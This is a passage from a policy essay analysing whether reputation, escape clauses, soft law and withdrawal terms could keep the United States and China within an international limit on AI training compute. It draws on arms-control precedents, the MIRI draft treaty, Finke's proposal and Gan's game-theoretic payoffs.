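In the call-centre example, the countries keep the full 100 or 95 even if the United States breaks its word, and the only loss is reputational. This is a strange assumption for a compute limit. If one side secretly trained a model far above the ceiling, the other would have little reason to keep complying, and the danger the limit was meant to prevent might already have arrived.

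The following variations are not Guzman's, but they keep his probabilities and his penalty of 30. Suppose first that a violation destroys the whole benefit. The strong terms are then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35

and the weak terms are worth

0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 30 = 82.5

The case for weak terms is now much stronger, because each time someone cheats, the parties lose the agreement's benefit as well as a reputation. Weak terms would be preferable even if they yielded a benefit of only 43, compared with the original 100.

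But a weak compute limit might yield less than that. If a ceiling is high enough to admit the models that the parties fear, it gives them very little protection, however faithfully they observe it. Suppose it delivers only 20 of the 100. The weak terms are then worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15

and the strong ones, at 35, are better despite the even chance that someone will break them. They would remain better until the chance of a violation reached about 65%.

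The choice therefore depends on how the benefit of a limit falls as the ceiling rises. If the parties mainly want a slower and cheaper race, a ceiling ten times as high may still preserve much of the benefit. If they fear a particular level of capability, most of the benefit may vanish once the ceiling allows enough compute to reach it, and nobody knows how much compute that is.

These figures also assume that a violation only returns the parties to where they would have been without an agreement. It could leave them worse off, for example if the compliant state responded to its sudden weakness with a rushed and dangerous project. If each violation did a further 50 of damage, the strong and weak terms in the last comparison would both be worth 10. If the damage were greater, the weak terms would again be better, though neither would be worth much.

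Another problem is that Guzman's states maximise only their joint payoff. That is reasonable for call centres, but a dangerous model could harm people in countries that took no part in the negotiations. Suppose that a strong limit is worth 200 to the rest of the world while it holds and a weak one 40, and that Washington and Beijing still value the weak one at 95. They would choose the weak terms, by 82.5 to 35, even though the strong terms would be better for the world as a whole, by 135 to 118.5.

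Wider membership might help. Guzman expects tribunals to be more common in agreements among many states, because members then receive more of the benefit of learning who cheats. A treaty that includes nearly every country, as MIRI wants, would also bring the harm to others into the negotiations. But most of those countries could accept a low compute ceiling without changing their plans, and the two governments that would have to give up the most could still refuse to sign.

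### Permission to break the rule

An escape clause lets a party suspend its promise in stated circumstances without leaving the agreement. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), for example, lets a country temporarily protect an industry from a surge of imports. Guzman explains these clauses the same way he explains why agreements omit tribunals. They make a state more likely to depart from the main rule, but reduce what it loses when it does.

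His logic suggests how many additional departures the parties would tolerate. The strong terms in the earlier example were worth 35, with a 50% chance of violation and no benefit after a violation. If an escape clause made every departure lawful and penalty-free, the agreement would be worth 100 times the chance that nobody used the clause. The parties would be better off with the clause unless it raised the chance of a departure from 50% to more than 65%.

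Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, give a different reason for such clauses, which Guzman regards as compatible with his own. In their model, leaders who sign a trade agreement know their own country's current political situation, but not how strongly industries in either country will later demand protection. Those demands may change if prices shift, a new technology eliminates jobs, or an industry gains political influence. A leader under severe pressure might break an agreement that she would rather preserve, and a rigid punishment could then end it. If she can instead suspend the rule for a time, accept a penalty and return, the agreement survives and her country keeps its reputation for cooperation.

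In their account, if suspending an agreement carried no penalty, states would do it constantly. If the penalty were too high, they would break the agreement outright whenever the pressure became severe, and the escape clause would be useless. Suppose a state loses 9 by breaking an agreement and 4 by suspending it. When protection is worth 6, the state would comply if there were no clause, but with one it suspends. When protection is worth 12, it would otherwise break the agreement, but with the clause it suspends and later returns. If suspending lost it 10, it would never use the clause, because breaking the agreement would lose it less. A clause with a moderate penalty therefore reduces compliance in ordinary years but preserves the agreement in bad ones.

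Rosendorff and Milner also think that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude. They build on the political scientist James Fearon's point that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. Hard bargaining would be a serious problem for a compute limit. A ceiling that roughly froze the frontier would also tend to preserve the leading country's advantage, so the country behind would have good reason to hold out for better terms. If either side could suspend the limit later, the initial terms would matter less.

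An escape clause is harder to accept in a compute agreement than in a trade agreement because the benefits of a suspension outlast it. When a country ends temporary trade protection, imports resume and the other side has lost a few years of sales, but a country that ends its suspension of a compute limit still has the model it trained in the meantime. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the other side tolerates an escape because it may want one itself later. It would be much less tolerant if the first state to escape could gain a lasting lead. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Strategic Arms Limitation (SALT) agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no escape clause like those in trade agreements, which suggests that security negotiators have seen a similar problem. A state that no longer wants to be bound by an arms agreement more often has to leave it altogether, through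 a withdrawal clause.

### Promises that don't bind

Governments can also put a promise in writing and declare that it is not legally binding. International lawyers call this soft law. A private firm would seldom leave an important final agreement unenforceable, but states routinely do.

Guzman is unconvinced by the usual defence of soft law, that it is flexible, because a state wants flexibility for itself but not for its partner. Governments that fear particular emergencies can write an escape clause for them and keep the rest of the treaty binding. He accepts that domestic politics explains part of the appeal, since a government can usually make a non-binding agreement faster and without its legislature. He attributes the rest to loss avoidance. Breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking a non-binding accord, so governments that expect a fair number of violations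 may prefer the accord.

Guzman and Meyer give loss avoidance as one of four explanations. Another, delegation, fits a compute limit fairly well. States sometimes break a rule to change it rather than to profit from others' compliance. Soft law makes this easier, which is useful if the rule is likely to become outdated, as a ceiling in FLOP would, and if some state or group of states can be trusted to update it. A leading state could lower its own ceiling and press others to follow without renegotiating a treaty. But soft law would also make it easier for that state to raise its ceiling and describe its larger training run as an update.

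Their other two explanations have less to do with cheating. States may use soft law to coordinate, when everyone gains from following the same rule and nobody gains from departing from it. A shared format for reporting AI incidents might work this way, but a compute limit would not, because each side would be tempted to exceed it. States may also let a tribunal or an international organisation issue non-binding interpretations of a binding rule, which shape what everyone expects without states having to consent again. A technical body could issue such interpretations on how to count training compute.

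The SALT II agreement shows that a promise can influence behaviour without binding anyone. As Guzman and Meyer recount, President Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification either, but it promised to observe the terms for as long as the Soviet Union did. Both countries followed them for several years. This is encouraging for an informal compute limit, but it is weak evidence for reputation, because the American promise depended explicitly on Soviet compliance.

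Guzman and Meyer describe soft law as a range between fully binding treaties and purely political positions. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI would lie close to the political end. Governments could try to strengthen such an understanding later, but Guzman gives a reason to doubt that states would still consent. Some people want trade sanctions to back a declaration on workers' rights by the International Labour Organization, which has almost no means of enforcing it. Guzman replies that states accepted the declaration without sanctions, and that nobody can infer from this that they would have accepted the same duties with sanctions attached. A government that endorsed a voluntary limit on training compute might likewise reject the same limit in a treaty with penalties.

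### Missing penalties and shallow promises

States may leave penalties out of a treaty and still expect violations to be punished. Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* that states design the detailed provisions of agreements to solve particular problems of cooperation, such as incentives to cheat, and tests this view on a random sample of agreements in economics, the environment, human rights and security. By that reasoning, negotiators may deliberately omit penalties, for instance because the strongest parties can punish a violator without a clause authorising it. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips without any compute treaty, and it could tighten those restrictions after a breach whatever the treaty said. So if China complied with a compute limit that carried no penalties, it might be protecting its supply of chips rather than its reputation.

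Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states mostly comply with their agreements because most agreements require them to do little that they would not have done anyway. Such agreements need hardly any enforcement, but deeper ones need more because they give states a real incentive to cheat. If they are right, the high rate of compliance with international law is very weak evidence that reputation could deter states from breaking a deep limit on training compute.

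This explanation is hard to distinguish from Guzman's by looking at treaties, because Helfer is surely right, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, that form and substance are closely linked. Under both accounts, shallow terms and weak enforcement should appear in the same agreements. For Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, enforcement is weak because shallow terms don't need it. For Guzman, states may have made the terms shallow because they could not punish a violation without waste. His survey of treaties fits his account, since 12 of the 20 with compulsory dispute settlement were investment treaties, under which a government that seizes a foreign company's assets owes it compensation. But the survey covers only 100 treaties and sorts them by a single clause, so it cannot rule out the alternatives.

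The two accounts agree that governments would probably sign only a shallow limit if reputation were their only sanction. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be very deep, because it would forbid anyone to repeat training runs that companies had already completed by 2025. A ceiling just above the largest run that either country planned would be easy to agree on and easy to keep. It would become deeper in one sense over time, because developers would want larger runs, but better algorithms would make the permitted runs more dangerous. The depth of a proposed limit depends on which planned training runs each government would have to cancel or shrink. If there were none, years of perfect compliance would not be evidence that reputation had deterred anyone.

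## How would a state lawfully leave or suspend a compute limit?

The main treaties limiting nuclear weapons have let a party withdraw after giving notice, and some have expired. If a compute limit had similar terms, the United States or China could withdraw or let it expire without breaking the agreement.

A state might still be able to leave a compute limit lawfully if the treaty had no exit terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the rules from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that would then apply. A party may withdraw if all the others consent, if the parties originally meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It may also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change transforms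 what they still have to do. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone who negotiated a compute limit would have foreseen that possibility.

Leaving a treaty is fairly ordinary. Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, although only 191 of those agreements lost any members. He also cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60% had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. States most often have to give six or twelve months' notice and seldom have to give a reason.

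### Notice and "supreme interests"

Arms control agreements are unusual in requiring a state to give a reason for leaving. The standard formula lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. As Helfer points out, the withdrawing state generally decides for itself whether events meet this test. The formula therefore stops hardly any state from leaving, but it makes a government explain itself to the governments that will later decide how far to trust it. If they find the reason weak, they learn that the government will leave a treaty without a strong one.

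The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. He did not have to accuse Russia of anything, and argued instead that the treaty kept Americans from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Finke thinks the treaty resembles a compute limit, because both sides gave up a possible military advantage and accepted limits on future technology as well as existing weapons. A government could likewise leave a compute limit because of a new algorithm or a third country's data centres, even if its treaty partner was fully complying.

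North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did much less to protect its reputation. Article X contains the same formula and requires three months' notice (not six, as Finke's survey states). North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute with international inspectors, and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and announced that it would leave within a day, on the grounds that the rest of the notice period had already passed. According to Finke, many parties do not recognise this withdrawal, and some, including the United States, consider North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. A lawful exit protects a state's reputation only if others accept that it was lawful, and they are less likely to do so if the state was already under suspicion when it left.

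Withdrawal terms also have to cover war. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires six months' notice, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all worried about Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave, which they could do because they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it declared that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no suspension clause. A wartime ban on leaving a compute limit would probably meet the same response, since a government at war would have an urgent use for better military AI.

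### Treaties that run out

Some arms treaties set the earliest date on which they can end. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size and number of battleships, had to last until at least the end of 1936. Any party could end it for everyone, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice, and did not have to give a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

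New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. The treaty had a provision for withdrawal but none for suspension. Both governments then voluntarily kept to the numerical limits, according to a Russian foreign ministry statement carried by BusinessDay.

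In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after it expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he had answered Russia before the deadline. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026).

What followed is unclear. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, released two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. On 11 February Wolf (2026) reported that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* described reports that the two countries would work on a successor as somewhat hopeful. But by October *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian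 newspaper Kommersant, reported that there was no treaty, no tacit understanding and no negotiations. It said this was because Washington did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. On 19 October, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi at a summit in China the following month.

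Expiry probably damages a state's reputation less than any other exit. When New START expired, neither Russia nor the United States broke a promise or had to claim that its supreme interests were in danger. Each could also blame another country. Russia called the American silence "erroneous and regrettable", and the United States pointed to China. Other governments would find it hard to say who had ended the limit, so they would have little reason to trust either country less.

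### A limit that loosens when an outsider exceeds it

Negotiators can also write a treaty whose limits loosen when a country outside it does what the members have promised not to do. The best-known example is the London Naval Treaty of 1936, which the United States, Britain and France signed without Japan and Italy. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Under Article 4, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. The limit rose because Japan refused to accept it.

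Article 25 was broader. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a battleship, aircraft carrier or submarine above the limits, each member could depart from them as far as it thought its national security required (copy in the National Library of New Zealand). A member that felt threatened by any other country's construction could build larger cruisers than the treaty otherwise allowed, after notifying the others and giving its reasons. The others could then do the same. A member at war could suspend whatever obligations it thought its defence required, and the others could also suspend theirs if consultations failed.

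The members used these terms in 1938. Japan would not disclose what it was building, so the three governments raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The clause worked in that no member had to leave or break the treaty, and each could blame Japan for the larger ships. But the members were responding to a guess about Japan's plans that was much too low.

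A similar clause in a compute limit might let each member train above 10^24 FLOP once an outsider had done so. This would reassure governments that they wouldn't have to hold back while another country overtook them, but it would also let one incautious country with enough chips free every member from the limit. If members could decide for themselves how far to exceed it, as they could in 1936, an outsider's run slightly above the ceiling might permit American and Chinese runs a hundred times as large. A member could also help an outsider exceed the limit to free itself. Negotiators could reduce these risks by capping each member's response at the size of the outsider's run, but members would then need to know that size, and the outsider would have no duty to disclose it.

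### What the MIRI draft would demand of a departing state

The MIRI draft has no end date and borrows the supreme-interests formula for withdrawal. Its other exit terms are far stricter than those in nuclear treaties. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, prove that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the control of the agreement's governing council or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

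After a state left, members could still take what the draft calls Protective Actions against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression if it met the draft's conditions.

Under the draft, a government could not lawfully leave in order to train a larger model, because it would first have to give up the chips. If it kept them, it would violate the withdrawal terms and damage its reputation as much as any other violator would. Lawful exit is therefore open mainly to states that do not want to train larger models. Scher and colleagues do not assume that the text alone would keep states in the agreement. They note that North Korea left the NPT and accepted sanctions, and they suggest that a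 real treaty might add stronger mechanisms, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

Changing the ceiling would be easier than leaving, at least on paper. A technical body would test new models and propose changes, and its director could alter the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and either of the council's initial members, the United States and China, could veto it. Amendments to the main text would also need the council's consensus, while other countries could only make recommendations. The technical body could permit exceptions above 10^24 FLOP for work it considered safe, such as medical technology, but these would also be subject to a veto.

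The veto prevents a government that regrets the limit from loosening it alone, but it also lets that government block any tightening. If better algorithms made training runs of 10^24 FLOP dangerous, a state that wanted stronger models could refuse to lower the ceiling without breaking the agreement, and the limit would become weaker every year as algorithms improved.

The draft's terms on thresholds and withdrawal contain no counterpart to the 1936 clause. If an outsider trained above the ceiling, members would still be bound by it and would try to stop the outsider, beginning with measures such as trade restrictions. This prevents one country's breach from releasing all the others, but it depends on members being willing and able to coerce the outsider.

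### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke makes less optimistic assumptions: the NATO countries and China have signed a compute limit, some countries with less AI capability have not, and no signatory can switch off another's chips. Finke argues that the main reason to comply would then be the reputational cost of a violation. The value of a good reputation would be uncertain, because it depends partly on whether states with advanced AI would still gain from trading with states that lack it.

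Finke surveys earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none specifies a condition for ending the treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early. The omission matters more for AI than for biological weapons, since most people who want a compute limit expect to lift it one day. Finke argues that a good condition for raising the limit would track the real level of risk, leave no doubt about whether developers had met it, respect each government's freedom to change its mind, and have some precedent. These aims conflict, because a fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection with safety, while a panel of experts might judge safety better but overrule a government that disagreed.

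Finke would postpone agreement on when the limit can be relaxed, much as governments dealt with the ozone layer in two stages. In the Vienna Convention of 1985 they agreed mainly to do research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. For AI, the limit would come first because the technology moves so much faster. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

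An expiry date shifts the burden of acting to governments that want to keep the limit. Under the MIRI draft, a government that wants to escape the limit must give notice and defend its decision. Finke's plan instead requires supporters of the limit to persuade the other governments at the end of year five, when any government that wants to be rid of it can reject every proposed condition as too lax or too strict. Finke recognises that developers might use the last months before an expected expiry to prepare for larger runs, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. By then, better algorithms would also have made the permitted compute about 240 times as effective, if they kept improving threefold a year.

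The four-month notice period is based on the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre, which took around four months. If a non-signatory obtained enough chips for a training run at the compute limit and began building a data centre for them, a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, citing the ABM Treaty and the NPT as warnings.

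That is a sensible way to protect a signatory from an outsider, but it does little for the signatories that stay. They would want a long notice period, such as MIRI's twelve months, to give them time to respond to the withdrawal. The leaving state would want a shorter one, such as Finke's four months, so that it was not still bound by the limit while the outsider caught up.

### A state gives notice and then trains

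Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres and gives four months' notice on 1 January. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, the whole fleet performs 10^20 operations a second. If the state begins training as soon as it is free, on 1 May, it reaches 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 / 10^20 = 10,000 seconds

or a little under three hours. By 12 May it has completed a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the old ceiling. Real training runs waste much of a chip's capacity, but even at a third of this speed the state would pass the ceiling in about eight hours and finish the larger run in five weeks. It could also have spent the four months lawfully collecting data, building more data centres and testing its methods in runs below the limit.

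The other states therefore have little time to respond beyond the notice period itself. Whether four months is enough depends on what they need to do. If they have as many chips as the withdrawing state and only want to avoid falling behind, they can make the same preparations during the notice period, but they must also be free to start training on the same day. In a treaty between two states this is automatic because, as Helfer notes, one party's withdrawal ends the treaty for both. In a treaty among many, the others remain bound until they have given notice themselves and waited out the notice period. If they take thirty days to decide, the first state gets a thirty-day head start. A longer notice period does not shorten it, because everyone has to wait longer. A clause freeing the others at the same moment would remove the head start, much as the 1936 treaty did for cruisers.

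But if the other states fear the model itself, joining the race does not help them. They have four months to talk the departing state out of leaving, buy it off or threaten it. Under the MIRI draft, they would have twelve months, and the chips are meant to be gone by the end of that period.

The departing state might also decide not to wait. If it trained above the ceiling on 1 February, it would break a commitment that still had three months to run. Inspectors at the data centre would probably know at once, but three hours would leave them little time to respond. The more effectively other states used the notice period to prepare sanctions or their own training runs, the more reason the departing state would have to cut it short. Other governments might also treat the breach as less serious than usual because the state had openly announced its departure.

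### Does a lawful exit make defection cheaper?

In the earlier worked example, a state lost 9 if others were certain to discover its violation, and 2.7 on average if the chance of discovery was 30%. Suppose the state would gain 5 from a secret training run. If it withdrew lawfully instead, suppose it would lose only 1 in reputation, because some governments would think it a poor partner, and forewarned rivals would reduce its gain by another 1. Both figures are invented, and we would need evidence to know what states have actually lost by withdrawing. The state's choices are then worth the following amounts.

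| Choice | 30% chance of discovery | Certain discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 |
| Violate in secret | 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Leave on easy terms | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 |
| Leave and give up the chips | 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 | 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 |

When discovery is unlikely, the state would cheat if it had no lawful way out. An easy exit would lead it to withdraw openly instead, which at least warns the others. When discovery is certain, the state would comply if it had no lawful way out, so an easy exit is what ends the limit. Good inspections therefore make a lenient withdrawal clause more harmful, because the clause then replaces compliance rather than cheating. Strict terms like MIRI's keep the state in when it expects discovery, but they leave secret violation as its best choice when it doesn't.

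The table assumes that the state has already signed, and an exit clause may be why it did. Helfer compares such clauses to insurance. They let governments accept deeper commitments, and persuade more of them to join, because each can leave if the agreement turns out badly. The option to leave matters especially for AI, because a government could change its view of the dangers and benefits within months. If Washington or Beijing would refuse a limit that it could not leave, a lenient clause does no harm, since the alternative is no limit.

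Helfer also gives the case against easy exit. A state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in complying, and a state that can leave easily can threaten to do so whenever it wants better terms. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States pressured the International Labour Organization and UNESCO by withdrawing or threatening to withdraw. Under a compute limit, each government might keep its engineers and chips ready in case another gave notice, which would make a withdrawal more dangerous. A leading state could also threaten to leave unless the others accepted a higher ceiling.

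Concern for its reputation for honesty can hold a state only to what it has promised. If a treaty lets a state leave on four months' notice and decide for itself whether its reasons are sufficient, the state has promised little more than four months of restraint at a time. A government could keep that promise, leave when training a larger model became attractive enough, and still be believed the next time it made the same promise.

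## Is the gain from breaking a compute limit too large for reputation to outweigh?

Guzman himself doubts that reputation can do much for arms agreements. In *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002), he argues that international law is more likely to affect events "when the stakes are relatively modest", and is therefore unlikely to affect many of the subjects that get the most attention, including the laws of war, territorial limits and arms agreements. Andrew Blandford, an American lawyer, quotes the passage in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* to dispute it.

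Guzman accepts that a state loses more reputation by breaking an important promise than a trivial one. He lists four things that affect the loss: how severe the violation is, why the state committed it, how many others know of it, and how clear both the promise and the violation are. By these criteria, a state proven to have exceeded an agreed compute ceiling a hundredfold would badly damage its reputation. But Guzman thinks the incentive to break a promise also rises with its importance. The reputational loss is limited to the cooperation other governments would otherwise have offered, while what a state might hope to gain has no similar limit.

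### The last-round problem

The repeated-game condition described earlier, in which a state weighs a one-time gain against years of lost cooperation, assumes that the state will still want that cooperation after the violation. A state that expected a lasting lead from AI might not want it. Game theorists call this the last-round problem. For example, a builder who depends on recommendations has a reason to do careful work for every customer except the last one before he retires. The state would have more control than the builder over when the last round came, because it could choose when to start the forbidden run.

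The United States and the Soviet Union did not face this problem to the same degree. Blandford notes that they dealt with each other repeatedly, which allowed them to form reputations and cooperate. Their arms treaties also left each side with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If the Soviet government had secretly built a few hundred extra missiles, it would still have faced a rival able to destroy it and would still have wanted another treaty.

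Whether the same would be true after a breakout in AI depends on what the more advanced system could do. If it gave its owner a few years of faster economic growth, the owner would still need foreign markets, raw materials and allies, and would be hurt by having lost their trust. If it could disable a rival's nuclear forces, or let its owner get by threats what it used to bargain for, whether other governments trusted the owner's promises would matter much less. Finke had a similar doubt about trade between states with advanced AI and states without it.

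### The payoffs in Gan's model

Gan quantifies the temptation to defect with a model in which two governments have agreed to pause and each secretly decides whether to keep to the pause or advance. The model covers a single round of decisions and allows no punishment after a successful breakout, so the last-round problem is built into it.

A country receives a value Y from surviving, and an additional value Z if it has full strategic control of what follows. If neither country breaks out, each can expect a share χ (chi) of that control. Active development costs c and pausing costs d. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, and its probability is p₀ if both countries pause, p₁ if one advances alone and p₂ if both race. The four payoffs to each country are:

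- both pause: (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- it breaks out and its rival does not answer: (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- both race: (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- it waits while its rival advances: (1 − p₁)Y − d

For illustration, Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and χ at 0.5, and subtracts 0.8 for development and 0.2 for pausing. The three probabilities of catastrophe are 10%, 20% and 40%. Cooperation is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The other two payoffs are calculated the same way.

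| Payoff to one government | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each government does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both advance and each receives a payoff of 1.0. If both had paused, each would have received 2.5. To change this result, Gan relies on inspections and on the rival's readiness to restart its own programme.

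Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z. The model is useful for identifying what would have to be true for reputation to deter defection, but it cannot be used to estimate how strongly the United States or China would be tempted to defect.

### How much reputation would have to be at stake

Reputation does not appear in Gan's model. The calculations from here on add it to the model's figures, and they are not Gan's own unless the text says so. Suppose that a government which breaks out suffers a reputational loss L with probability q, and that nobody responds in any other way. It will comply if

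3.2 − qL ≤ 2.5

which means that L must be at least 0.7/q. If discovery is certain, a loss of 0.7 is enough. If the chance is 32%, the loss must be about 2.2.

Gan finds that a 32% chance of timely detection is just enough to deter a breakout when the rival would respond by resuming the race. Being caught in time then lowers the violator's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. To deter a breakout at the same chance of discovery, reputational damage alone would have to hurt a government as much as losing its entire advantage over its rival.

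Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so 2.2 is nearly one and a half times what the agreement itself is worth. A violator would have to lose other cooperation worth that much. This might happen to a country with many close allies and valuable treaties, if all its partners reacted. It is hard to see how the United States and China could lose that much in their dealings with each other, since they have so few agreements of comparable value.

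Even a reputational loss of 2.2 is probably too small to deter a government from breaking the limit. In the model, a country that advances alone causes a catastrophe 20% of the time, and its government would then have no reputation to lose. If the loss matters only when the country survives, it must be about 2.7.

The required loss also depends heavily on the value of control. With the other figures fixed, the temptation to break out is

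0.35 × Z − 0.7

Each additional unit of Z adds 0.8 to the value of a breakout, because the violator expects to control everything if it survives. The same unit adds only 0.45 to the value of cooperation, which leaves each side with half. At Z = 2, a government gains nothing by cheating. Doubling Z from 4 to 8 triples the gain from cheating, from 0.7 to 2.1, and raises the required reputational loss to about 6.6. There is no reason to think the available reputational loss would also triple, and it would shrink if a larger Z means that the winner needs other countries less.

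The two governments may also be unequally tempted to break the limit. Suppose both expect the leading country to end up with 60% of the control and the other with 40%. Cooperation is then worth about 2.9 to the leader and 2.1 to the follower, while an unanswered breakout is still worth 3.2 to either. The follower would gain about 1.1 by breaking out, three times the leader's gain of about 0.3. To be deterred at a 32% chance of discovery, the follower would need to have about 3.3 of reputation at stake and the leader only about 1.1. A limit that preserved one country's advantage would therefore require a larger potential loss of reputation to deter the country that was behind.

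### A violation as a sign of danger

None of these figures settle what L should include. Besides lost treaties, Blandford would count the losses a state suffers when it looks dangerous. Other governments may arm or form alliances against the violator, and may also refuse it informal help such as military bases, overflight rights and votes at the United Nations. He argues that these losses will normally be far larger than those from exclusion from treaties, because they threaten the violator's security.

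The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states band together against whichever state threatens them most, and that they judge a threat by a state's total power, distance, offensive capability and apparent intentions. Intentions are the hardest of these to observe. A state that accepts limits on its weapons gives others some reason to think it means no harm, and breaking the limits removes that reason.

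The second idea is Thomas Schelling's focal point, a clue that lets people coordinate without an agreement. If a bystander steps into a jammed intersection and starts directing traffic, drivers follow his signals because each expects the others to. Blandford argues that a clear violation similarly draws many governments' attention to the same danger at once. An arms build-up that broke no rule would also worry them, but they would find it harder to agree on whether to respond.

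A compute ceiling would give a clearer signal than most security commitments. Blandford contrasts written limits with the position of Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat who tried in 1907 to work out whether Germany meant to dominate Europe. Crowe could only judge whether Germany went beyond the "legitimate protection of existing rights". Inspectors who found a run of 10^26 FLOP under a ceiling of 10^24 would know that the limit had been broken, though they might still have to argue about whether the violation was dangerous. Blandford accepts that states find it harder to coordinate when they no longer regard violations as a good guide to threat, as with the Treaty of Versailles before the Second World War. A fixed ceiling would have the same weakness if better algorithms made it obsolete.

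#### The evidence from the Cold War

President Harry Truman's turn against the Soviet Union is Blandford's best-documented case. In 1946 Truman asked his special counsel, Clark Clifford, to assess whether the Soviet Union was keeping its agreements. Clifford and his assistant George Elsey listed fifteen agreements that they said it had broken at least in part. They concluded that it wanted world domination and advised Truman to support the democracies it endangered and to reject any disarmament proposal while Soviet aggression remained possible. Truman announced American aid to Greece and Turkey six months later, and NATO was founded in 1949. If the broken agreements contributed substantially to that policy, breaking them hurt the Soviet Union far more than losing a few treaties would have.

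It is difficult to say how much the violations contributed. Elsey recalled that Truman seemed to base too much of his attitude on the "rather narrow point" of whether the Russians kept agreements, which supports the argument. But the Soviet government had also refused free elections in Eastern Europe and kept troops in northern Iran, and in 1948 it blockaded Berlin. Western governments would have feared a state that did these things even if it had promised nothing. Blandford agrees that the violations were not the only evidence of a threat. He also cites the historian Melvyn Leffler, who argues that both the United States and the Soviet Union complied with some wartime agreements and disregarded others. American officials did not see their own country's violations as evidence that it was a threat.

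The political scientist Jonathan Mercer attributes this difference to people's tendency to blame an adversary's bad behaviour on its character but excuse their own or a friend's as a response to circumstances. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, President Ronald Reagan called it "an act of barbarism" that reflected the nature of Soviet society, but when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner five years later, he attributed it to the situation. If Mercer is right, Beijing would reject even a good American excuse for exceeding a compute limit, while America's allies might accept a poor one.

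The effect on deterrence is mixed. An adversary would react strongly to a violation, but it might already have expected the worst and armed accordingly, leaving the violator little reputation to lose with it. The violator has more reputation to lose with its friends, but they are also the most inclined to forgive.

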